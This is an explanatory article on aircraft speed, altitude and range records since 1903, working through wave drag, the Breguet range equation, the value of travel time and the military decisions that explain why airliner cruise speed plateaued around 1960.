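# Aircraft performance records since 1903 and why airliners stopped getting faster

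## How aircraft performance is measured and what limits it

Aircraft performance includes how fast, how high and how far an aircraft flies, and how much it carries. All of these grew quickly for about sixty years after the first powered flight in 1903. Since about 1960, however, airliners' cruise speed, which is the speed they hold for most of a normal flight, has stayed at roughly 850 to 900 km/h. Military pilots have flown far faster, and Concorde, a British and French airliner, carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound until 2003. The usual explanation for the plateau in cruise speed is that engineers could build faster airliners but too few people would pay to fly in them, so the limit was economic rather than physical. Judging that explanation takes some aerodynamics and some arithmetic about time and money.

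### Record performance and service performance

A record is what one aircraft achieved on one flight, while service performance is what airliners achieve on flights that passengers can book. The two can differ greatly because a record crew may need to hold its speed for only a few seconds, while an airliner has to do so for hours, day after day, with passengers aboard and fuel in reserve. According to Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Flight Range & Endurance*, the longest non-stop airline flight in early 2025 covered about 15,350 km from Singapore to New York in a scheduled 18 hours and 50 minutes, in an Airbus with room for 161 passengers. That is an average of 815 km/h.

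The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world air sports federation in Lausanne, decides which flights count as official records. In the aeroplane section of its Sporting Code, FAI (2024) recognises four absolute world records: altitude, distance, greatest payload and speed. Pilots can attempt the speed record on a 3 km or a 15 km course. On the 3 km course, the aircraft makes four runs in alternating directions within 30 minutes and stays within 500 metres of the ground. On the 15 km course, it makes two runs in opposite directions within 45 minutes, without that height limit. The record speed is the average of the runs, so a steady tailwind one way cancels the headwind on the way back. The pilot may not descend more than 100 metres while flying the course, which rules out diving for extra speed. A new record must beat the old one by at least 1 percent.

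Record claims go through the pilot's national air sports body for ratification. FAI (2026) requires a preliminary notice within 7 days of the attempt and a complete file within 120 days, with certificates from official observers who watched the flight or checked its recorded data. The record becomes final after 90 days without an appeal. Observers can be strict about evidence. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the crew of the SR-71, an American reconnaissance jet, flew its 1976 record course on two successive days because cloud on the first day made it impossible to verify the altitude.

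FAI's absolute records cover every kind of engine, including rockets, but "absolute speed record" commonly means the highest officially ratified speed of a crewed, air-breathing aircraft that takes off under its own power. This definition excludes rocket planes that a larger aircraft carries aloft. The record also excludes secret air force flights, so aircraft may have flown faster than the official figure.

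### Lift, drag and thin air

In steady level flight, the upward force from the wings (lift) equals the aircraft's weight, and the thrust from the engines equals the resistance of the air (drag). The higher the lift-to-drag ratio, the less thrust the aircraft needs to carry a given weight. For example, an aircraft weighing 180 tonnes with a ratio of 18 needs 10 tonnes of thrust. *Quest for Performance* (Loftin, 1985) treats the ratio as the measure of cruising efficiency because, for a given weight and engine efficiency, it is proportional to the miles flown per pound of fuel. Loftin's values for propeller aircraft range from about 6.4 for early fighters to about 16 for large transports.

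At ordinary speeds, drag has two main parts. Drag from friction and pressure on the airframe grows with the square of speed. Drag from producing lift shrinks with the square of speed, because a faster wing has to push each parcel of air down less. Total drag plotted against speed is therefore a U-shaped curve, with the least drag at the bottom. A jet flies furthest on a load of fuel at somewhat above the speed of least drag. In Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's simplified model, the best speed is about 1.32 times the speed of least drag, and drag there is only about 15 percent higher.

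According to Loftin, the top speed of an airframe of a given size and smoothness rises roughly with the cube root of engine power. Doubling the speed therefore takes about eight times the power.

Height offers a way round part of this. The formula for lift is

lift = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. At 11 km, a typical height for an airliner, the air has about 30 percent of its density at sea level. To hold up the same weight at the same lift coefficient, V has to rise by the square root of 1/0.3, or about 1.8. The lift-to-drag ratio stays the same, and so does the drag. An aircraft that could fly at 490 km/h at sea level can fly at about 900 km/h up there on the same thrust. There is a cost, since thin air also reduces the most thrust an engine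 can give, but most jet engines use fuel best at height.

By this reasoning airliners ought to go on climbing and speeding up. They meet another kind of drag first.

### Mach number and wave drag

The Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so Mach 1 falls from about 1,225 km/h at sea level on a mild day to about 1,060 km/h at airliner cruising height. An airliner flying at 900 km/h at that height is at Mach 0.85.

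The Mach number determines how much the air compresses. NASA's *Role of the Mach Number* shows that when air speeds up by a small percentage, its density falls by that percentage times the Mach number squared. At Mach 0.3, a 1 percent change in speed changes the density by 0.09 percent, which a designer can ignore. The same change in speed changes the density by 0.72 percent at Mach 0.85 and by 4 percent at Mach 2.

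An aircraft also sends out pressure pulses that travel at the speed of sound. Well below Mach 1, they move ahead of the aircraft and the air has time to move aside. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains that near Mach 1 the pulses bunch together into a shock wave, an almost instantaneous jump in pressure, temperature and density. Shock waves cause extra resistance called wave drag, which begins before the aircraft itself reaches Mach 1 because air accelerates as it passes over the wing and goes supersonic there first.

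Mason, in aerodynamics notes from Virginia Tech, writes that this rapid drag rise limits cruise speed, and marks its start at the Mach number where the drag coefficient climbs at a rate of 0.10 per unit of Mach number. An airliner with a lift coefficient of 0.5 and a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 has a drag coefficient of about 0.028. At that rate, going from Mach 0.85 to 0.86 adds roughly 0.001, so the drag coefficient rises by nearly 4 percent for a gain in speed of just over 1 percent. At higher Mach numbers, the drag coefficient climbs even faster.

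The "sound barrier", as NASA notes, was only an increase in drag near Mach 1, and an aircraft with enough thrust can fly through it. Staying above Mach 1 for hours brings further difficulties. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Supersonic Flight Vehicles* notes that the airframe heats up at high Mach numbers, so its structure and materials must withstand the temperature.

### The Breguet range equation

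One equation ties these quantities to the distance an aircraft can fly:

range = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

- V is the cruise speed.
- c is the specific fuel consumption, the fuel an engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust. If fuel and thrust are both in tonnes, its unit is simply "per hour".
- L / D is the lift-to-drag ratio.
- W₁ is the aircraft's weight at the start of the cruise and W₂ its weight at the end. The difference is the fuel burned.
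- ln is the natural logarithm.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Brequet Range Equation* (2002) gives a short derivation. Thrust equals drag, which equals weight divided by L / D. In an hour, the aircraft burns fuel equal to thrust times c and flies a distance V. So each tonne of fuel carries the aircraft (V / c) × (L / D) / W kilometres, where W is the weight at that moment. Adding up these distances as W falls from W₁ to W₂ gives the logarithm.

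As an example, a large subsonic jet might start its cruise at 300 tonnes and end it at 200, flying at 900 km/h with a specific fuel consumption of 0.6 per hour and a lift-to-drag ratio of 18. These round figures fall within the typical ranges for modern aircraft in Radovitzky's *Breguet Range Equation*, which are 15 to 20 for the lift-to-drag ratio and 20 to 40 percent for the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful propulsion. V / c is then 1,500 km. Multiplying this by the lift-to-drag ratio gives 27,000 km, and multiplying again by ln(300 / 200), or 0.405, gives a range of about 10,900 km. When its mass has fallen to 250 tonnes, the aircraft burns about 9 kg of fuel per kilometre.

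The logarithm means that each extra tonne of fuel adds less range than the one before, because the aircraft has to carry it. The first 100 tonnes took this jet 10,900 km. If the same jet could lift another 100 tonnes and start at 400 tonnes, it would fly only about 7,800 km farther. On the same figures, a flight as long as Singapore to New York would burn 43 percent of the starting weight as fuel, which leaves little of that weight for passengers. Range does rise in proportion to the lift-to-drag ratio, so a 10 percent better ratio gives 10 percent more range.

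This idealised equation leaves out take-off, climb and landing, and holds speed and lift-to-drag ratio constant as the aircraft gets lighter. To keep both constant, the aircraft has to rise gradually into thinner air as it burns fuel, by about 2.5 km in this example. Real airliners approximate this by climbing in steps. They also land with fuel in reserve. American instrument-flight rules require a 45-minute reserve, which is about 5 tonnes for this jet.

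Speed is on the top line of the equation, so a faster aircraft would fly further if nothing else changed. But wave drag lowers L / D, and c also depends on speed. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, a short answer from 2009, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela says fuel economy is the main issue and engines are part of the reason. Modern airliner engines have large front fans that send most of the air around the core, up to 93 percent of it in the newest designs of the time. They burn less fuel for the same thrust but are most efficient at lower speeds. Drela adds that a slower aircraft can have a less swept wing, which makes it smaller, lighter and cheaper.

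Suppose a designer doubles the speed of the example jet to 1,800 km/h, which halves its lift-to-drag ratio to 9 and doubles its specific fuel consumption to 1.2. The jet can now fly about 5,500 km on the same 100 tonnes of fuel. That is still enough to get from London to New York, but it burns twice as much fuel per kilometre.

### What a saved hour is worth

Burning that fuel saves passengers time, but each doubling of speed saves less time than the one before. Flight time is distance divided by speed, so each doubling cuts it in half. The table shows this for a 5,500 km flight, ignoring climb and descent. The last column shows what the saved time is worth to a traveller who would pay $50 to save an hour.

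| Cruise speed | Flight time | Time saved by the doubling | Worth at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 km/h | 12.2 hours | | |
| 900 km/h | 6.1 hours | 6.1 hours | $306 |
| 1,800 km/h | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours | $153 |
| 3,600 km/h | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | $76 |

Time on the ground weakens the effect further. If getting to and through the airports takes a total of four hours, going from 450 to 900 km/h cuts the total journey time by 38 percent, and going from 900 to 1,800 km/h cuts it by 30 percent. Short routes gain even less. On a 1,000 km flight, doubling the speed from 900 km/h saves 33 minutes.

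What a traveller will pay to save an hour is the value of time, and it allows a simple comparison between a slow ticket and a fast one:

full cost = fare + value of time × hours

Suppose a 5,500 km flight costs $600 at 900 km/h and $900 at 1,800 km/h. For a traveller who values time at $50 an hour, the full cost, meaning the fare plus the value of the travel time, is $906 on the slow flight and $1,053 on the fast one, so the slow flight is the better choice. At $200 an hour, the totals are $1,822 and $1,511, and the fast flight is better. The break-even point is about $98 an hour, so whether the fast airliner makes money depends on how many people on that route value their time above that. This calculation is crude because it treats an hour asleep in a flat bed the same as an hour in a cramped seat.

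The fare has to cover the operating cost per seat, which is what an airline spends to fly one seat over a given distance, including fuel, crew, maintenance and the aircraft itself. Flying faster lowers some of these costs. A crew paid by the hour costs less per kilometre, and an aircraft that makes more trips a day spreads its purchase price over more flights. A faster airliner can cover its costs if these savings, plus any extra its passengers will pay, exceed the added cost of fuel, maintenance and a more complicated aircraft.

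### Kinds of limit, and the S-curve

A limit is physical when nobody can build something with known means. For example, nobody can build a cable from the ground into orbit, because no material we can make at that length is strong enough. A limit is economic when people can build something but too few will pay what it costs. Chemists can extract gold from seawater, but doing so costs far more than the gold is worth. A limit is legal when firms could build and sell something but the law forbids it. Many ordinary cars could cruise at 200 km/h, but most countries don't allow it.

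In practice, these limits overlap. Wave drag is a physical limit, but it also raises an airline's fuel bill, which cheaper fuel or a better engine would lower without changing the physics. The shock waves of a supersonic aircraft also reach the ground as a loud noise, the sonic boom, and Drela notes that many countries banned supersonic flight over their land because of it. The bans are a legal limit, but they also reduce the number of available routes, which leaves fewer aircraft to share the cost of development. To identify which limit stopped a particular project, it helps to ask what would have happened if only that limit had been removed.

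Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. Bacteria in a closed flask grow this way until the food runs out. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the quantity measured, t is time, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time of fastest growth, when y is half of K. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exponential. If K were twice as high and t₀ came one early doubling time later, the early part of the curve would look almost the same. Anyone with only the early data therefore has to estimate the ceiling from something else, such as physics or the market.

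A flat performance curve can also mislead. Loftin describes the development of the aeroplane as a series of plateaus. On each one, designers refine one basic type in small steps until a combination of new technologies, or occasionally a wholly new idea such as the jet engine, makes a higher plateau possible. If this is right, the limit applies to one type of aircraft, and the curve for that type is little help in predicting when the next will come or how well it will perform.

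## The absolute speed record, 1903 to 1976

The absolute speed record rose from 25.65 mph in 1906 to 2,193 mph in 1976, and nobody has beaten it since. The table gives the record at seven points in that period.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | mph | km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 25.65 | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 126.6 | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 | 755 |
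| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet with afterburner | 1,132 | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet with afterburner | 2,070 | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet with afterburner | 2,193 | 3,530 |

### Pistons and propellers

The early gains came from stronger engines and smoother airframes. The full version of Loftin's cube-root rule accounts for both by dividing engine power by drag area. An aircraft's drag area is the size of a flat plate, held square to the wind, that would have about the same drag. The Fokker E-III, a German fighter of the First World War, had a drag area of 12.6 square feet. The P-51, a much larger American fighter of the Second World War, had a drag area of 3.6 square feet. With the same engine power, that difference alone would make an aircraft about 52 percent faster.

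Racing teams increased power and reduced drag at the same time. Seaplanes held the record from 1927 to 1939, partly because long stretches of open water let them take off and land fast, so they could have small wings. The Italian Macchi M.C.72 reached 440 mph in 1934 with an engine of about 3,100 horsepower, compared with about 160 for the Deperdussin of 1913. The Macchi was 3.5 times as fast, which by Loftin's rule takes about 42 times as much power for each unit of drag area. Its engine was only about 19 times as powerful, so the rest had to come from streamlining. This implies that its drag area was less than half the Deperdussin's, even with two floats underneath.

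The propeller then became the obstacle to flying faster. Its tips rotate as well as travel forward, so they move faster than the aircraft. At the 1939 record speed of 755 km/h, the tips of a three-metre propeller turning 1,700 times a minute would move forward at 210 metres per second and around at 267. These motions are at right angles, so the tips' total speed would be √(267² + 210²), or 340 metres per second, which is Mach 1 at sea level. At that speed, shock waves form on the blades, and more of the engine's power goes into overcoming drag instead of producing thrust.

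Piston-engined aircraft have gained little speed since 1939. In 2017 Steve Hinton Jr. flew a modified P-51 at 531 mph, 13 percent faster than the Messerschmitt flew in 1939. Loftin describes the technology as having reached a plateau by the end of the Second World War, with little expectation of major improvement.

### Jets, swept wings and titanium

Jet engines allowed higher speeds because they need no propeller and lose much less thrust as the aircraft speeds up. Thrust is useful power divided by speed, so an engine that supplies a fixed power through a propeller produces half as much thrust at twice the speed. In November 1945 a British Gloster Meteor set the first official record of the jet age, at 606 mph.

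Jets soon met wave drag, and designers responded by changing the wing. The compression of air over a wing depends mainly on the component of the airflow perpendicular to the leading edge. On a wing swept back 35 degrees, that component is 82 percent of the flight speed, so at Mach 0.9 the wing behaves roughly like a straight wing at Mach 0.74. Thinner wings also help, because the air speeds up less as it passes over them. The swept-wing American F-86 Sabre took the record to 671 mph in 1948.

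Afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the jet's exhaust, supplied the thrust to go beyond Mach 1. According to Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*, the F-100 became the first jet fighter to break the sound barrier in level flight in 1953, and the F-104, which could exceed Mach 2, was in production by 1956. In March 1956 the British test pilot Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a research aircraft with a thin triangular wing, at 1,132 mph. The aircraft had first flown only 17 months earlier, according to his paper, *Part 2 Some Features of Flight Testing on the Fairey F.D.2*. American and Soviet pilots then took turns breaking the record until it stood at 1,666 mph in 1962.

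A single family of aircraft set the last two records. Lockheed built the A-12 for the CIA, the YF-12A as an interceptor to shoot down bombers, and the SR-71 for air force reconnaissance. All three used the J58, a turbojet with an afterburner. Above about Mach 2, six large tubes carried a fifth of the air from the compressor straight to the afterburner, so the engine worked partly like a ramjet, which relies on forward speed to compress the air. Above Mach 3, the air inlet supplied 54 percent of the thrust, the exhaust nozzle 28 percent, and the core engine only 18 percent.

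Most of the airframe was titanium, which is much lighter than steel and stays strong at temperatures that ruin aluminium, but is hard to work with. Invention & Technology reports that early samples could break when they fell off a desk and that a drill bit wore out after 17 holes. Panels made in summer tended to fall apart because workers had washed them in tap water, which contained more chlorine at that time of year. The airflow through one of the inlets would also suddenly break down, making the aircraft swing violently to one side. A faster control system largely cured this.

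### How fast the record grew

If a record rises from v₁ to v₂ in t years, its growth rate and doubling time are

r = ln(v₂ / v₁) / t

doubling time = 0.693 / r

From November 1906 to September 1913, for example, the record rose 4.9-fold in 6.9 years, which makes r about 0.23, or 23 percent a year. This is a continuous rate, which compounds to 26 percent over a full year. At lower rates, the difference between the continuous and compounded figures is small.

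| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 23% | 3 years | 15 mph |
| 1913–1939 | 5% | 14 years | 13 mph |
| 1906–1939 | 9% | 8 years | 14 mph |
| 1945–1965 | 6% | 11 years | 75 mph |
| 1965–1976 | 0.5% | 135 years | 11 mph |

The record's yearly gain rose from 14 mph over the whole propeller age to 75 mph in the jet age, while its yearly percentage growth fell from 9 to 6 percent. The percentage fell despite the larger gains because 75 mph is a smaller share of 1,500 mph than 14 mph is of 50 mph. Progress after 1945 therefore appears to accelerate when plotted in miles per hour but to slow when plotted in percentages.

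The fall in the percentage growth rate depends heavily on the first few years, though. The record began low because the earliest official flight was slow. The Wright brothers had flown at about 38 mph in 1905, and starting from that speed cuts the annual growth rate up to 1913 from 23 percent to about 15 percent. After 1913 the rate hardly changed for half a century, at 5 percent a year with propellers and 6 percent with jets.

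On either measure, growth nearly stopped after 1965. The last gain, of 123 mph, did not require a new generation of aircraft. The SR-71, which achieved it, first flew in December 1964, before its sister aircraft set the 1965 record.

### A jump in 1956?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched the same series for sudden jumps in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020). It took its figures from Wikipedia's list without verifying them and used only official records. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation:

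jump in years = (new record − last record) / past yearly gain − years since last record

The past yearly gain is the slope of a straight line between the first and last points of the earlier trend. For the Fairey Delta 2, the line runs from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, at 7 mph over the ground, to an F-100C at 822 mph in August 1955, a gain of 15.8 mph a year. Twiss added 310 mph, or 19.6 years' worth, in just over half a year, so the jump is 19 years. It is the only jump in the series above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is modest by the standards of the wider project. Grace (2020) reports that ten events across the project's 37 technological trends clearly put progress more than a century ahead of the earlier trend.

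AI Impacts also found that average growth rose from 16 mph a year before the Fairey Delta 2 to 129 mph a year afterwards. The second figure covers the period from the 1955 record to 1965, so it includes the Fairey Delta 2's jump. Starting from the Fairey Delta 2's record instead lowers the average to 103 mph a year. Choosing a later end date lowers the average even more. Growth from the 1955 record averages 66 mph a year up to 1976 and 19 mph a year up to 2026.

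The size of the jump depends on extrapolating the earlier trend as a straight line. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate analysis of historical trends, points out that whether a point counts as a jump depends on the model used to extrapolate. An exponential curve through the same two points grows by 9.3 percent a year. On that curve, Twiss's 38 percent gain equals about three and a half years of progress, and the jump shrinks to three years. AI Impacts leaves the choice between a line and an exponential to its researchers' judgment. The line is the better choice here because the average gain stayed between about 13 and 22 mph a year over each long stretch from 1906 to 1955, while the percentage rate fell sharply.

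Part of the jump probably came from flying higher. Until 1953 pilots set their records close to the ground, in dense air. The 1955 record was the first set at high altitude, about 40,000 feet, where there is much less drag. The official figures for the early 1950s therefore understate how fast the best jets could fly.

Wars and secrecy distort the series in other places. No official record was set between April 1939 and November 1945, but a German rocket aircraft, the Me 163A, secretly reached 624 mph in October 1941. By AI Impacts' method, that would have been a jump of about nine years, just under the threshold. The A-12, which first flew in 1962, also in secret, could fly higher and faster than the SR-71, so the official record may have lagged behind the true one by some years. Brian Shul, an SR-71 pilot, later wrote that he exceeded Mach 3.5 over Libya in 1986 while avoiding a missile.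 The date and size of any single step are therefore uncertain, but the broad pattern of a steep climb after 1945 and a halt in the 1960s still holds.

### The flight of 28 July 1976

Officials wanted to celebrate the 200th birthday of the United States with the flight that set the standing record, according to Woolen's *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*. According to Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds*, the air force first considered and rejected a speed flight around the world, then looked at what a crew could achieve on a typical training flight. The unit searched the record book and found three absolute records within its reach.

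FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) reports that Eldon Joersz, the pilot, and George Morgan, who managed the reconnaissance systems, flew a straight 25 km course twice at 80,600 feet and about Mach 3.3. They had privately hoped for 2,200 mph and were a little disappointed when they fell 7 mph short. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the official record file, lists the flight in the turbojet group and now marks that class record as retired because FAI changed its rules. The speed is still the highest FAI has ratified for a crewed, air-breathing aircraft. Under the 1 percent rule, a challenger would need to reach about 3,565 km/h.

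This record was close to the speed that air force crews had flown in service for ten years, around Mach 3.2. No air force was paying for a faster aircraft.

### Heat at high speed

Going much faster than the SR-71 means dealing with more heat. Air that comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft turns its energy of motion into heat, and its temperature becomes

T₀ = T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and M is the Mach number. The formula follows from conservation of energy. Each kilogram of air has V² / 2 of energy of motion, and warming it by one degree takes an amount of energy called c. In air, the square of the speed of sound equals 0.4 × c × T. Since V is M times the speed of sound, V² / 2 equals 0.2M² × c × T, which is enough to raise the temperature by 0.2M² × T.

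Between about 11 and 20 km up, the standard air temperature is −56.5 °C, or 216.65 K.

| Mach number | Aircraft that cruises at this speed | Air temperature at the nose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Modern long-haul airliner | −25 °C |
| 2.04 | Concorde | 124 °C |
| 3.2 | SR-71 | 387 °C |

The record flight reached Mach 3.3 at 80,600 feet, where the standard temperature is slightly higher, about −52 °C. The formula predicts about 430 °C for these conditions, close to the FAI's report of an engine temperature approaching 427 °C. Pratt & Whitney had designed the J58 to take in air at about 430 °C, so it had little margin left.

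Most of a fast aircraft's skin is cooler than the air at its nose, partly because the skin radiates heat away, but Invention & Technology reports temperatures above 600 °F (316 °C) on the SR-71, far too hot for aluminium. At Mach 4, the air at the nose would reach about 640 °C. Heat makes each further increase in speed more expensive because it requires rarer materials, special fuel and more maintenance. On average, an SR-71 could fly only about once a week.

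### Why air forces stopped paying for speed

Governments had paid for nearly every record since 1945 because they expected faster bombers and fighters to win wars. Missiles weakened the case for faster military aircraft. Invention & Technology describes two American projects, the B-70 bomber and the F-12B interceptor, that would have made Mach 3 ordinary in military flying.

A bomber needs a high lift-to-drag ratio to fly supersonically all the way to Moscow and back, but shock waves lower that ratio. Early designs for the B-70 would have flown supersonically only near the target, and with their extra fuel tanks they would have weighed up to 750,000 pounds, one and a half times as much as the B-52s of the day. In 1956 Alfred Eggers and Clarence Syvertson, engineers at NASA's predecessor, proposed putting the engines in a box beneath a triangular wing, so that the shock wave from the box would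 raise the air pressure under the wing and add lift. North American Aviation used this principle to design a bomber that could fly its whole mission at Mach 3, and won the contract in December 1957.

Two years later the White House cut the planned fleet of 62 bombers to a prototype. Missile programmes were taking a growing share of a budget that had not grown to match. In 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, which flew at about 70,000 feet, the same height as the B-70. The loss showed that height alone was no protection, though it did not prove that missiles could hit a Mach 3 bomber, because the U-2 was slow. In 1961 President Kennedy confirmed the decision and called the bomber "unnecessary and economically unjustifiable", given the missiles to come.

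The F-12B, a proposed production version of the YF-12A, came closer to being built. In one test, a YF-12A flying at Mach 3.2 launched a missile that brought down an uncrewed bomber 120 miles away. The general in charge of air defence expected that 93 F-12Bs could protect the whole country. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, judged that slower, cheaper interceptors would be enough to meet the Soviet bomber threat. Congress voted money for production several times, but McNamara refused to spend it. He then had the tooling for the whole family of aircraft cut up and sold as scrap for seven and a half cents a pound.

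Bomber crews began flying low to avoid Soviet radar. Fighter designers focused on agility and electronics, and their aircraft generally stay below Mach 2.5. Great speed had clearly worked only in reconnaissance, where no enemy ever shot down an SR-71. But satellites and drones came to do most of that work without risking a crew, and the air force retired the SR-71 in 1989, briefly returned a few to service, and retired it for good in 1998.

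Without the heat problem, a Mach 4 bomber would have been cheaper, but missiles would still have competed with it for money and threatened it in the air. Without missiles, the air force would probably have bought its Mach 3 bomber, since it had a workable design and wanted the aircraft. The military speed race therefore ended mainly because missiles could do the same job for less money. This is an economic limit in a broad sense, although the customer was a defence ministry and not an airline passenger.

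### Flying faster than the record

People had flown much faster before 1976, but in aircraft that do not qualify for the absolute speed record. The X-2, an American rocket plane that a larger aircraft carried aloft, reached nearly 2,100 mph in September 1956, six months after the Fairey Delta 2's record. The X-2's pilot, Milburn Apt, lost control in a turn and died. In October 1967 William Knight flew another air-launched rocket plane, the X-15, at 4,519 mph (Mach 6.7), more than twice the SR-71's record.

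An aircraft whose engine takes its oxygen from the air can go faster still. In November 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached about 6,750 mph. It used a scramjet, a kind of ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. A rocket first had to carry it up to speed, and the scramjet ran for only about ten seconds.

So the laws of physics do not limit aircraft to Mach 3.3, or even to Mach 9. These flights are weaker evidence of what engineers could have built for daily use, because the X-15's engine ran for only a minute or two at a time and neither aircraft could take off from a runway. Nobody has yet shown that a crewed aircraft can take off under its own power, cruise for an hour at Mach 5 and fly again the next day.

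Interest in the SR-71 has recently revived. D'Urso and Cenciotti report in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* (2026) that NASA moved one of the aircraft indoors for inspection, and Aviation Week's *NASA Asked Several Former SR-71A Staffers To Help Secret Restart* (2026) describes a quiet project to fly it again. Trevithick writes in *New X-Plane To Be Announced At Max Power Airshow* (2026) that in November NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, deflected a question about the missing aircraft. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway write in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* (2026) that new engines could push the airframe past its known top speed.

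Roblin (2026) argues in *The Case Against Resurrecting the Mach 3 SR-71 Blackbird* that the spare parts and expertise are gone and that uncrewed aircraft would cost less. Companies such as Hermeus and Destinus are already developing fast drones, which need no cockpit or life support. Drones cannot take the absolute speed record, because it requires a crew.

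## Altitude, range and size records

The altitude, range and size of aircraft also grew quickly at first and then levelled off, though at different times. The altitude record for air-breathing aircraft dates from 1977, the weight record from 1989 and the distance record from 2006. Each growth rate in the tables below covers the period since the row above and uses the same formula as the speed record rates.

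### Altitude

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Altitude | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | Wright Model A | Piston | 110 m | |
| 1913 | Nieuport | Piston | 6,120 m | 80% |
| 1938 | Caproni Ca.161bis | Piston | 17,083 m | 4.1% |
| 1955 | English Electric Canberra | Jet | 20,079 m | 1.0% |
| 1959 | Lockheed F-104 | Jet | 31,513 m | 10.5% |
| 1977 | MiG-25 (E-266M) | Jet | 37,650 m | 1.0% |

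Each extra kilometre of altitude is harder to gain because the air gets thinner. Above 11 km, air density halves about every 4.4 km. An aircraft 4.4 km higher must fly 1.41 times as fast or have twice the wing area to get the same lift. It still needs about the same thrust, but its engine takes in about half as much air and produces roughly half the thrust. An aircraft with twice the thrust it needs at 11 km therefore reaches its ceiling at around 15.4 km, and doubling its thrust again would raise that ceiling by only another 4.4 km.

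Superchargers, which compress the air before it enters a piston engine, delayed the problem until pilots' bodies became a limit too. In 1933 Gustave Lemoine set a record of 13,661 m in an open cockpit, with oxygen but no pressure suit, and could go no higher because his eyes were icing over. Five years later Mario Pezzi reached 17,083 m in an Italian biplane. The record for piston aircraft has risen only 9 percent since then.

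Pezzi's record stood until a British jet broke it in 1948. The altitude record for crewed craft of any kind was set earlier, in November 1935, when two Americans reached 22,066 m in a balloon. No one went higher until a rocket plane did in 1951.

The jump in the late 1950s came from faster jets and a manoeuvre called the zoom climb, in which the pilot builds up speed in level flight and then pulls up steeply, trading speed for height. At 20 km and Mach 2.5, an aircraft moves at about 740 metres per second. If it lost nothing to drag, it could rise by

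v² / 2g = 740² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 28,000 m

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The MiG-25's record, which FAI's *Alexandr Fedotov (URS)* still lists as current, came in a near-vertical climb, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest altitude by an aircraft (official)*. At that height the air has about half a percent of its density at sea level, and the aircraft could not have stayed there. The record for level flight is much lower, at 25,929 m. Another SR-71 crew set it on the same day as the speed record.

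Rocket planes carry their own oxygen, so their engines can work in thin air. They reached 24 km in 1951 and, with the X-15, 108 km in 1963, an increase of 12 percent a year. Smithsonian magazine's *Who holds the altitude record for an airplane?* explains that the MiG-25 still holds the absolute record because the FAI lists air-launched flights separately.

The altitude record for rocket planes also barely rose after 1963. SpaceShipOne, a privately built rocket plane, beat the X-15 by only 4 percent in 2004. This suggests that the engine was not the only obstacle, because altitudes levelled off even after engineers had removed that obstacle. Few customers had a use for brief flights to such heights. Satellites could photograph the ground for years at a time, and anyone who wanted to go above 100 km could use a spacecraft.

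Airliners' cruising altitudes levelled off far below any of these records. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), found that the cruising altitude of propeller airliners had risen from about 3 km to about 7.5 km over 20 years. Long-range jets had then stayed at an average of 10.5 to 11.5 km for 35 years. The IPCC expected no significant rise in the fleet's average beyond 13 km in the next 50 years because of physical and cost limitations.

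The lift formula connects altitude and speed. To fly at 15.4 km, an airliner that now cruises at Mach 0.85 and 11 km would need to reach Mach 1.2, well into the region of wave drag, or have a wing with twice the area. The larger wing is possible but would be heavy, and the aircraft would also need larger engines and a stronger cabin to hold its air pressure.

### Range

| Year | Aircraft | Distance without refuelling | Growth per year |
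|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Wright Flyer III | 39 km | |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | 3,040 km | 32% |
| 1946 | Lockheed P2V Neptune | 18,080 km | 6.5% |
| 1962 | Boeing B-52H | 20,169 km | 0.7% |
| 1986 | Rutan Voyager | 40,212 km | 2.8% |
| 2006 | Virgin Atlantic GlobalFlyer | 41,467 km | 0.2% |

The distance record grew much more slowly after 1946. The B-52H, an eight-engined jet bomber, flew from Okinawa to Madrid, according to FAI's *Clyde P. Evely (USA)*. That was only 12 percent farther than the Neptune, a patrol aircraft with two piston engines, had flown 15 years earlier. Jet engines brought a large gain in speed instead. The B-52H took a little over 21 hours, according to Hernandez's *Record long-range bomber flight turns 50*, while the Neptune had taken more than two days.

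Air forces also had less need for bombers that could fly far on a single load of fuel, because tanker aircraft could refuel them in the air. An American B-50 crew had already flown non-stop around the world this way in 1949, covering 37,165 km.

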